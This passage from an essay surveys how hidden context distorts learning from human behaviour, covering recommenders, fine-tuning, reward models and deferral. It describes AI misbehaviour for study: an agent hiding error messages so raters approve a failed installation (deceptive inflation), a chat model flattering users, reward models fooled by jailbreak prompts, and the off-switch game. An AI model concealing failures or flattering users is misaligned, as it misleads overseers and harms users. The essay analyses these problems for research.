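expected value of a visit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the user wanted and benefited from. The second covers the part after that, which also makes the visit longer but only wastes the user's time.

Two hypothetical services both have *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. On one, people watch science videos with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0, so they watch ten on average and gain 10. On the other, people watch short clips with *q* = 0.83 and *p* = 0.8. They also watch ten on average, but they wanted only six, so their net gain is 2. A platform that measures only how long people stay can't distinguish them.

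Now suppose the second service tests small changes and keeps those that lengthen visits. If the changes only make the clips more moreish, visits grow from 10 clips to almost 12, while the value of a visit falls from 2 to almost zero. After the next small change, a visit does more harm than good, and the user's thoughtful side stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. Because visits keep getting longer until the user quits, the user looks increasingly enthusiastic in the data.

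This model assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy, not just to earn advertising money, so the failure comes entirely from misreading their behaviour. It does not imply that moreishness is always bad, because content that grips people may also be more enjoyable. In that case, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point and then diverge.

### Hidden reasons or weak self-control

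Recording more about a person's situation can correct errors caused by hidden context, but not those caused by weak self-control. If the chemist recorded who had a cold, the learner would stop recommending cough sweets to healthy people. Even if the host at the party knew everything about the guest's situation, including how hungry they were, the empty bowl would still be a poor guide to what the guest wanted.

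By this test, the errors about cars and cable television come from hidden context. The buyers knew about the styling and the programmes, and nothing in the data suggests that they regretted their choices. Bias from the earlier recommender also comes from missing information, but the log omits the platform's reasons rather than the user's. The short-clip example involves only weak self-control, because Kleinberg and colleagues built their model that way.

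The difference is seldom this clear in real logs. Somebody who watches plumbing videos for four hours may be unable to stop, or may have a burst pipe. Hiding the videos would take them from the second person just when they were needed, and offering more would make it harder for the first person to stop.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a person's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, so someone who visits less and less often but stays for hours each time may be struggling with self-control. But this pattern may also be deliberate, as when a student avoids an app during exams and binges on it afterwards.

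The Twitter results probably reflect both compulsion and sound reasons that the log omits. A person may linger on an infuriating political tweet because they can't help it, or because they want to correct a friend's mistake but don't want more tweets like it. The survey recorded what people wanted to see but not why they engaged, so it measures the size of the gap without identifying its causes.

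Another result suggests that people want to see some of the hostility in their feeds, rather than reading it only because their self-control lapses. Milli and colleagues simulated a third version of the feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had read and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry than Twitter's ranking and contained fewer political attacks, but almost all of the reduction in attacks came from removing those on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, even though readers could have rejected each one.

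## Human feedback used to train language models

Developers of language models ask people what they want more often than social networks do. They pay writers to produce example answers for a model to copy and raters to choose the better of two model answers. They also collect clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their chat products, and these clicks resemble a recommender's logs. Hidden context enters each kind of data at a different point. A writer may know facts that the model lacks, a rater may have unrecorded reasons for a choice, and a user decides whether to press a button at all.

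### Copying writers who know more than the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, to reproduce example answers. It is a form of imitation learning, so it can go wrong whenever the person who wrote the answers used information the model lacks. Suppose a pharmacist answers questions about ibuprofen with each customer's medical record open. One customer in 20 takes warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen dangerous. The pharmacist begins those customers' answers with "Because you take warfarin" and never says this to anyone else. A developer then trains a model on the transcripts, which leave out the medical records.

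The model will say the same words to one customer in 20, more or less at random. Of 1,000 customers, 50 take warfarin. The model will tell 50 customers that they take it, but only two or three of them do, and it will fail to warn the other 47 or 48 customers who take it. Asking would work better, but the transcripts contain no examples of asking because the pharmacist never needed to.

*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the general argument. If *h* is the information that the writer had and the model lacks, a model that copies perfectly produces each answer with probability

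P(answer) = Σ P(answer | *h*) × P(*h*).

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing *h* and then writing as confidently as someone who had seen it. The main concern in the post is that a developer who forgets to supply one relevant fact gets a fluent answer based on a guess, with no warning. Conversely, a model that has more information than its writers had can request information it doesn't need, because the writers needed it.

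*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how such a guess affects the rest of the answer. A language model writes a piece of a word at a time and predicts each piece from all the text so far, including its own. In the pharmacist's transcripts, "Because you take warfarin" appeared only when the customer took warfarin. If the model produces the phrase by chance, it continues with the advice that followed in the transcripts, although the probability that this customer takes warfarin is still 5%.

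Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being told where the prize was, picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize:

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

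P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The model uses the first line when it should use the second. Vuorio and colleagues tried to remove this causal delusion, and their machine with five levers comes from a paper by Ortega and colleagues. That paper shows three runs of 20 pulls in which the learner treats its own pulls as evidence. In two of them the learner settled on a bad lever, and in one of those it pulled the same bad lever 19 times. In three runs with the correction, the learner had found the good lever by the end.

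A language model should treat the user's replies as evidence about the user, and its own words as interventions that provide no such evidence. Training it to do this requires an expert who can say what they would have written at each point in a conversation that the model has partly written. Finished transcripts are not enough, because once the model departs from a transcript, the rest of the transcript no longer shows how the user would have responded.

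Ortega and colleagues describe these delusions as unrelated to observational confounding, the kind of error an analyst makes with the ward's records. Both involve a hidden common cause, but here the model itself produces the misleading evidence. The harm also depends on how much customers reveal in the conversation. If they usually list their medicines, the model has little left to guess. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the effect on the levers but do not measure it in a language model.

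### Training on unfamiliar facts

The missing information can also be a fact about the world that the writer knew or looked up. Many researchers have suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to invent others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short factual questions such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and counted the fact as unknown if none was right. By this test, 36% of the questions involved unknown facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

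The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered new questions less accurately. A simple formula accounts for most of the variation between runs:

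accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. After 50 passes through a dataset containing only unknown facts, the model correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right.

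In that last result, the model lost access to facts it once had, which the pharmacist example doesn't quite predict. Copying better-informed writers should lead a model to guess at facts it hasn't learned, but should not make it lose facts it has. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared three explanations: the model learns to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts, it runs out of room for facts, or new facts interfere with similar old ones.

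A small model was trained to assign 10,000 made-up places to various countries, then tested on real places it had previously located correctly. Some of the made-up places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, and two more sets had names between these extremes. The table gives the average similarity, before training, between the model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities. A similarity of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

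| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new places, realistic names cut accuracy by 39 points and random identifiers by no more than 4. All the new facts were equally unfamiliar, so a habit of answering regardless should have lowered accuracy equally in every row, as should a shortage of room. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause. They prevented most of it by penalising the model for drifting from an earlier version's answers, which reduced the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to 2 in their main experiment while still letting the model learn new facts.

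Much of the damage Gekhman and colleagues found may therefore have little to do with hidden context. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the model had already learned, so their experiment could not detect a tendency to guess about things it had never learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence of this tendency. When asked about something unfamiliar, fine-tuned models imitated the answers their training data gave to unfamiliar questions.

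In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit using answers written by volunteers and other contributors to a public dataset. They split each answer into separate claims and asked the 4-billion-parameter base model five questions about each factual claim. They counted a claim as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. About a fifth of the factual claims that the model would normally have learned to copy did not count as known.

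They then trained three versions of the model on the same requests. Each version's training data had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the share of known claims in the answers differed. The table shows how each version responded when asked for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Correct claims | Correct, as a share of claims made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
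| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This result is closer to what the pharmacist example would lead us to expect. A model trained to copy claims it could not have made itself almost never declines to answer, although its training data contained as many refusals as the others'. The version trained only on known claims is more cautious, but its answers are less informative. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the top row and 12.6 in the bottom row. The experiment covers only one small model and one dataset.

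Some confident invention can be explained without hidden context. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the persistence of such invention to the way developers grade models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. This grading would encourage guessing even if the people who wrote the demonstrations knew only as much as the model.

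### Comparisons and the Borda count

Raters who compare two answers have their own reasons for choosing, even though they don't have to write anything the model doesn't know. Reward models usually rely on the noisy-choice formula for two options, called the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))). The score *r* depends on the request and the answer, and the formula has no term for who the rater was or what they had in mind.

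Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed how hidden context affects the scores a reward model learns from raters' comparisons. They count as hidden context a rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, any information available to the rater but not to the reward model, and even passing errors of judgement. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the data are unlimited, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

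An invented example shows how this can mislead. A chatbot can answer a question about a painkiller with an exact dose, general advice, or a refusal. The raters are 60% nurses and 40% worried parents, and the reward model's training data doesn't record which group each rater belongs to.

| Answer | Value to nurses | Value to parents | Average value | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact dose | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
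| General advice | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The exact dose has the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to either alternative. But general advice wins the Borda count, because 40% prefer it to the exact dose and everyone prefers it to a refusal. The chatbot will therefore learn to give general advice, even if nobody ever wants a refusal. If a refusal had not been one of the options, the exact dose would have won.

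Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives general advice a score 0.31 higher than the exact dose, which implies that 58% of raters prefer it. Only 40% do, so a developer with data on all three pairs could notice the error. But many preference datasets contain only one pair of answers to each request, which makes such errors much harder to detect.

The nurses could make the exact dose win by falsely saying that they preferred a refusal to general advice. The Borda counts would then be 0.60 for the exact dose, 0.50 for the refusal and 0.40 for general advice. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive.

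Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use them to recover the ranking of answers by average value, even with unlimited data. The problem disappears if hidden context, such as a user's income, acts as random noise that affects every answer alike. It is serious when the hidden context matters much more for some answers than for others, as it does with the Pell Grant.

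They also tested the idea on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged which answer was more helpful in one half of the dataset and which was less harmful in the other, so combining the halves hides which standard a rater used. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both combined, then gave them pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model fails on a pair if it scores the harmful answer higher.

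| Training data | Failures on jailbreak prompts | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, using the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the paper's remedy, a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores. An answer that is useful but dangerous gets a wide spread, because some raters rewarded it and others penalised it. Training on the low end of the spread would steer a chatbot away from such answers. The benefit comes from this pessimism about answers on which raters' standards conflict, since the fourth row shows that modelling the spread does not help by itself. Pessimism suits harmful requests, but it could also steer the chatbot away from information about the Pell Grant, on which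 raters disagree just as sharply. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the table shows what the models would reward, not how a chatbot would behave.

### When the same person asks and judges

The Borda result assumes that hidden context is unrelated to the requests and answers a rater sees. If it is related, the reward model also faces confounding in the epidemiologist's sense. Researchers can treat a comparison as a small experiment, in which the request and the two answers are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. Predicting how people would judge new combinations then requires assumptions familiar from medicine:

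- A rater's choice depends on the text in front of them, not on what other raters saw.
- Among cases that look alike in the record, the text a rater sees is unrelated to the rater's unrecorded aims.
- Every kind of rater has some chance of seeing every kind of text.

Developers usually meet part of the second condition without trying, because the model generates both answers from the request and has no other information about the rater. But when the rater wrote the request, their aims and knowledge affect both what they ask and which answer they like, which creates a backdoor path from the wording of the request to the choice.

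Suppose 500 experts and 500 beginners each write one request to a programming assistant and then choose between a short answer and a long one. Technical wording is used by 90% of the experts and 10% of the beginners. The short answer is preferred by 90% of the experts and 20% of the beginners, regardless of how they worded the request.

| Wording | Written by experts | Written by beginners | Prefer the short answer |
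| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 450 | 50 | 83% |
| Plain | 50 | 450 | 27% |

A reward model trained on these choices treats technical wording as a cause of people wanting short answers, although the wording doesn't affect what length anyone wants. The error does no harm as long as the same mix of people uses the assistant. If a school adopts the assistant and its pupils paste in technical error messages they don't understand, the reward model will predict that 83% of them want a short answer when only 20% do.

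If the developer recorded who was an expert, the 50 beginners with technical requests would reveal the mistake. Without such beginners in the data, more records of the same kind would not help. Assigning requests to raters at random would also break the backdoor path, and 55% of raters would then prefer the short answer to either kind of request. But a rater doesn't know why a stranger made a request, so random assignment would replace one gap in the information with another. The developer could also ask raters for their reasons. Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, report that this approach has up to 1.5 times the accuracy of competing methods when conditions change.

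The crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's dataset both held the conversations and judged the answers as they went. Those working on harmlessness were trying to provoke harmful replies, so the standard crowdworkers applied was closely tied to the kind of request they wrote. This may partly explain the jailbreak results. Siththaranjan and colleagues used one prompt that asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. It looks like an ordinary writing task, and the crowdworkers who wrote ordinary tasks were judging helpfulness.

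### Who presses the thumbs-up button

One advantage of feedback from a chat product is that the person rating an answer is usually the one who wanted it. But most users never press thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose a service gives blunt answers to 1,000 randomly chosen users and flattering answers to another 1,000. The blunt answers satisfy 600 users and the flattering ones 500. If 5% of satisfied users press thumbs up after a blunt answer and 12% do after a flattering one, the blunt answers get 30 thumbs up and the flattering ones get 60. A count of thumbs up would therefore rank the flattering style higher, even though it satisfied fewer users.

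The service assigned the styles at random, so the distortion comes from users' decisions about whether to respond, not from confounding between users and answers. Dividing by the response rates would correct it, as in the film example (30 / 0.05 = 600 and 60 / 0.12 = 500). A recommender can record how likely it was to show a film, but a chat service cannot tell from its logs whether a silent user was satisfied, so it would have to survey some of the people who pressed nothing.

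Two proposals from 2026 try to train reward models on implicit feedback. *CausalRM* deals with clicks, copied text and upvotes. Some of these are mistakes, and people mostly respond to answers they feel strongly about. The method corrects for the mistakes by changing the quantity that training minimises, and for the uneven responses by using ideas from causal inference. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) add that implicit feedback contains no clear negatives. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have been content just to read it. People also respond to some kinds of answer more than others. For example, they copy code more readily than condolences. The conference summary, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, reports more accurate reward models and better results in later training on benchmark datasets. Both methods need an assumption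 about why people stay silent, and a good benchmark result does not establish that the assumption holds for a particular product's users.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In early May it explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It also said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

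Confounding explains at most part of this. If pleased users click more readily after flattery, as in the example, the clicks would overstate how many people wanted it. A thumbs up may also mean either that an answer was correct or that it was comforting, and a reward model can't distinguish the two. But the trial, which compared users of the new model with users of the old one, still suggested that people liked the update. A simpler explanation is that many people enjoy flattery at the time, in which case even complete and unbiased clicks would have rewarded it. That would be closer to the example of the bowl of crisps than to that of the ward. OpenAI's account lacks the figures needed to separate these explanations, and its remark about the weakened main signal suggests that the weight given to clicks mattered as well as their bias.

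### Raters who see less than the model

In the cases so far, people knew something the learner did not, but a rater can also know less than the model. When a language model works as an agent, running commands and reading web pages for someone, the rater often sees only a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF rewards in this case.

In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver successfully, which is worth +1 to the user, and then fails to install a second program, which is worth −5. In one run, the error message appears and the rater values the run at −4. In another, the assistant has added an instruction that hides error messages, so the rater sees only the successful installation and values the run at +1. Under the noisy-choice model with β set to 1, the rater prefers the run with the hidden error more than 99% of the time.

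Suspicion lowers the value a rater gives to a run with a clean screen, but the rater still prefers it to a run with a visible failure unless they are certain that the clean screen conceals one. If the rater thinks there is a probability *q* of a concealed failure, they value the run at 1 − 5*q*. Even at *q* = 0.9 this is −3.5, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

More generally, Lang and colleagues assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened and judges each run by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF takes these judgements as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the model to maximise

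*G*obs = the value of what happened, as the rater would estimate it from what they saw,

instead of the true value *G*. They prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happens, a policy that maximises *G*obs without being truly optimal must have at least one of two faults. It may make raters overestimate its results more than the best policy would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real value to correct raters' underestimates, for example by filling the screen with detailed logs to prove that it has been working. They call this overjustification.

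This is the reverse of confounding by indication. The record contains everything the rater used, and the error comes from what the rater never saw. Showing the rater the full log could remove the error, while recording the rater's reasons more fully might expose it but would not remove it. In the painkiller example, by contrast, the raters had seen everything relevant, and the reward model needed information about who they were.

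If the developer knows what raters believe when they see a given screen, it can work backwards from their choices to their values. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes determines the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. In other cases several sets of values remain possible, and choosing the wrong one can lead to a much worse policy. The developer also has to know the raters' beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes a way to use a less exact model of those beliefs, and suggests building it from the internal representations of existing AI models.

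Simulated people are common in this research. Lang and colleagues study raters that are formulas, and Ortega and colleagues use programs as experts. Gekhman and colleagues took their questions and answers from a database, and Kaplan and colleagues generated many of theirs. Real people supplied the central data in only two of the experiments described here. Contributors wrote the answers that Becker and colleagues used, but AI systems rewrote those answers and checked the resulting biographies. Crowdworkers made the comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. Their data include the standard the crowdworkers were asked to apply, but not what each of them knew or wanted when choosing.

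## Getting the missing information by experiment, question or deferral

If a coin toss decides who gets the drug on the ward, severity no longer affects treatment, so the difference in death rates shows the drug's real effect. But with 500 patients on the drug and 500 off it, about 315 would die, compared with 271 under the doctors' own choices, because the coin gives the drug to some mild cases who gain little from it and withholds it from some severe cases who need it.

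In the Utopamine example from the forum post *Problems with learning values from observation*, a system that learns human values only by watching people may conclude that their smiles are partly what makes them happy. A learner that could run experiments might test this by asking randomly chosen people to smile for a photograph, then checking whether they report being happier than the rest.

The post's author had pictured value learning as something an AI does by watching, because nobody wants to let a system act in the world before they trust its values. If watching is not enough, the system has to act on people before it knows what is good for them. The author asks how to make such a system safe enough to run the experiments it needs, but leaves the question open. One option is for the learner to propose experiments and for people to choose which to carry out. This would stop the obviously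 harmful ones, but people would still have to foresee the effects of the rest.

### What the coin toss throws away

Random assignment removes the doctors' reasons from the data, including the good ones. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) use an invented casino to show how much this can matter. A gambler's choice between the casino's two slot machines depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, although gamblers don't know this. The casino does, and its machines use sensors to detect drunkenness and adjust the chance of winning.

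| Gambler and lights | Drawn to | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who play the machine they are drawn to win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, so an inspector checks by paying random gamblers to play a machine chosen at random. They win 30% of the time on each machine, and the casino passes. A learner given either the gamblers' usual results or the inspector's would conclude that the two machines are equally good.

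The gambler's inclination reveals the missing information. Someone drawn to machine 1 must be in the first or last row, where machine 2 pays out 45% of the time on average. For someone drawn to machine 2, machine 1 also pays out 45% of the time on average. The best strategy is therefore to notice which machine you want to play and play the other one. This does as well as a strategy based on full knowledge of the drink and the lights, because the other machine is the better one in every row.

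An experimenter can discover this by stopping each gambler just before they play, recording the intended machine, and only then assigning one at random. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays and counted the expected wins lost by not always choosing the better machine. A standard learning algorithm lost 150, and one that also took the gambler's inclination into account lost 11. A third lost only 1 because it started with the win rates of ordinary gamblers, which already show what happens to people who follow their inclination. It only had to learn what happens to people who go against it.

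In a second version of the casino, gamblers who choose for themselves win more often on machine 1 (40% against 15%), but gamblers assigned at random win slightly more often on machine 2 (37.5% against 35%). Going against the gambler's inclination is again the best strategy. The three algorithms lost 84, 13 and 5 wins.

Stopping people and overruling their choices is easier in a casino than in a hospital. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical, and suggests using data on whether patients took the treatment they were assigned. Suppose rich patients always take a drug and poor patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it. Anyone who takes it without a prescription must then be rich, which is useful to know if rich patients are also healthier.

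### Combining a trial with ordinary records

A hospital that already has a trial and ordinary records may not need to overrule its doctors to get the missing death rates. On the ward, the trial shows that 250 of 1,000 patients would die if everyone were treated. The records show that 217 of those deaths would be among the 580 patients whom the doctors treat anyway. The remaining 33 would be among the other 420, a death rate of 7.9%. If no one were treated, 380 patients would die, including 54 of the 420, so the other 326 deaths would be among the 580, which completes the table.

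| Doctor's own choice | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated | Lives saved per 100 treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat (580 patients) | 37.4% | 56.2% | 18.8 |
| Do not treat (420 patients) | 7.9% | 12.9% | 5.0 |

This calculation does not use severity. If the hospital has only enough of the drug for 580 people, it now has good evidence for letting its doctors decide who gets it, whereas with the trial alone it could have done no better than a lottery.

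*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) develops this idea into a general method. Its rules use both the doctor's intended treatment and the patient's recorded data. Under each rule, the doctor follows the standard recommendation, does what they intended, or does the opposite, depending on the type of patient. In theory, the best such rule does at least as well on average as the doctors alone or the best rule based on the record alone, because both are rules of this kind.

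The method also tests for hidden context. If using the doctors' intentions improves results, the doctors must have been responding to something relevant that the record leaves out. Demonstrations alone could not show this. The test requires the trial and the records to cover the same population. If the trial had enrolled only younger patients, for instance, the subtraction would give the wrong answer.

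Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to 13,011 patients whom doctors had assessed for intensive care at 48 British hospitals. There was no trial, so they used the number of occupied beds as an instrument, because a full unit admits fewer people. Under the doctors' actual decisions, 86% of patients survived for seven days. The estimated survival rate was 93% (95% confidence interval 40% to 100%) under the best rule based on age, sex and a score for organ failure, and 97% (77% to 100%) under the best rule that also used the doctor's decision. Both intervals extend below 86%, so either rule might be worse than the doctors.

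Adding bed occupancy to the second rule raised the estimate to 98%. Occupancy affects what can be inferred from a decision. If doctors admit everyone when the unit is quiet but only severe cases when it is busy, an admission on a busy day is strong evidence that the patient is very ill.

### When human advice can be dropped

Consulting a doctor about every patient takes time, so a hospital would like to know when it is unnecessary. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, prove that a system can do just as well without the human's input if the human's decisions depend only on variables the system also observes. If the decisions depend on anything else, knowing them may help the system choose better, even when the decisions themselves are bad.

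Their example is a simulated clinic where a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician considers the patient's mood and income, which the system cannot see for privacy reasons, but uses them in exactly the wrong way. Under the physician, the patient is healthy at about 19% of visits. A system that ignores the physician does no better than choosing at random, and the patient is healthy at 50% of visits. A system that asks for the physician's decision learns to do the opposite, and the patient is healthy at 79% of visits.

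Zhang and Bareinboim also limited how often the system could consult the physician. When it could consult at no more than 10% of visits, it achieved about 11% of the possible improvement. At 50% it achieved 46%, and at 90%, 88%. The benefit was roughly proportional to how often the system could consult, and no small set of visits accounted for most of it. This may be specific to the simulated clinic, where the physician's decision is informative at every visit. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) notes that collecting human input is often most of the human effort in a decision, so a system that has to ask every time may save little work.

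All these methods take the goal as given, as does Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of emergency shifts. A rule designed to maximise survival may therefore overrule a patient who has asked not to go to intensive care.

### Intentions that change when someone uses them

The intended choice is informative only if people keep forming their intentions as they did before. Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge that this may not last. A doctor who reads that the best rule reverses their judgement about some group of patients will probably start to judge those patients differently. The system would then reverse a decision that the doctor had already corrected. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have intended had they not seen the results, but that question is hard to answer reliably.

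The problem gets worse with many decisions in a row. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that people have little incentive to think about a choice, or even to state one, if an algorithm will decide anyway. Their answers may become even less reliable after the algorithm has contradicted them several times.

Their solution is to let clinicians make the decisions at first and hand over to the algorithm later, at a time that can differ between patients. Early in an illness, a clinician may rely on how frail someone looks or on an informal remark about side effects. Later, the record includes test results and the response to treatment, so the algorithm is missing less information. It can also learn from the clinician's earlier decisions, which are trustworthy evidence because they determined what happened to the patient.

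Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial of blood-thinning drugs that took roughly this approach. For 79% of the patients assigned to a computer program, doctors set the doses for the first three weeks, until the program had enough data. The computer group's clotting measurements were closer to the target than those of patients whose doctors always set the doses. The trial had no group in which the computer set everyone's doses from the first day, so we can't tell how much the doctors' early decisions contributed.

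Laurendeau and colleagues prove that an ordinary trial combined with ordinary records is not enough to find the best time to hand over. Patients have to spend varying lengths of time in normal care before they enter the randomised part of the study. With two treatments and five decisions, the number of groups in the trial rises from 32 to 63.

### Asking for reasons

The most direct way to find out why someone made a choice is to ask. Manski argues for asking people what they expect, and Hwang and colleagues found that raters' reasons improve reward models. But reported reasons must be very accurate to correct a strongly confounded estimate.

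Suppose the ward's doctors write down whether each case is severe before deciding on treatment, and they make occasional random slips. An analyst then adjusts for the reported severity.

| Accuracy of the reports | Apparent effect of treatment on the death rate |
| --- | --- |
| No reports | +24.6 points |
| 90% | +9.0 points |
| 99% | −9.3 points |
| 100% | −13.0 points |

Even when reports of severity are right nine times out of ten, a life-saving treatment still appears to kill people. The doctors' decisions depend so heavily on severity that a few mislabelled patients distort the comparison. For example, most of the treated patients who were reported as mild are actually severe cases.

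The timing of the question also matters. Doctors who give their reasons after deciding may justify their decisions by calling every treated patient severe and every untreated patient mild. The analyst would then have no untreated patients recorded as severe to compare with the treated ones.

Some reasons are also hard to put into words. A doctor may be sure that a patient looks ill without being able to say why. An intended choice can still reflect that impression, which is an advantage over asking for reasons, but it combines everything the doctor noticed, believed and wanted into a single yes or no.

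### Asking again when the results are in

People can sometimes give better answers if they wait. In Lang and colleagues' software example, a rater approved of a clean screen that concealed a failed installation. The rater would have noticed the failure if they had tried to run the missing program before giving a rating.

*RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) proposes training language models on such hindsight feedback. Real consequences can take a long time to appear, so the method simulates them and shows the evaluator the result before they give a judgement. In studies with human users, models trained this way were better at helping people achieve their goals than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and people were more satisfied with them.

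This method helps when raters see less than the model, because it gives them the information they lacked. It does not reveal what a rater knew and the learner didn't. It also requires the simulation to predict the effects of actions correctly. A simulator trained on the ward's raw death rates would wrongly show treatment killing patients, and raters would learn to oppose it.

Waiting for real outcomes avoids errors in the simulation but can bring back confounding by indication. If the ward asked families to rate the treatment afterwards, 37% of the families of treated patients would be grieving, compared with 13% of the others, so the drug would get worse ratings than no drug.

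### Deferring to someone with different information

A system that is unsure what someone wants can also leave the decision to them. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant try to maximise the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The assistant treats the person's behaviour as evidence about the reward, and asks or waits when that is likely to lead to a better result.

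The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a simple case of deferral. The assistant can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides whether to allow the action. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to the person, who knows which. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2 on average, because the person will allow the action only when it is good. Waiting is always at least as good as the other two options if the person is rational and knows everything relevant, and if waiting has no drawbacks of its own.

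*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a person and an assistant each know something the other doesn't. In its main example, the person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

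| Operating system | Value of running old-style code | Value of running new-style code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
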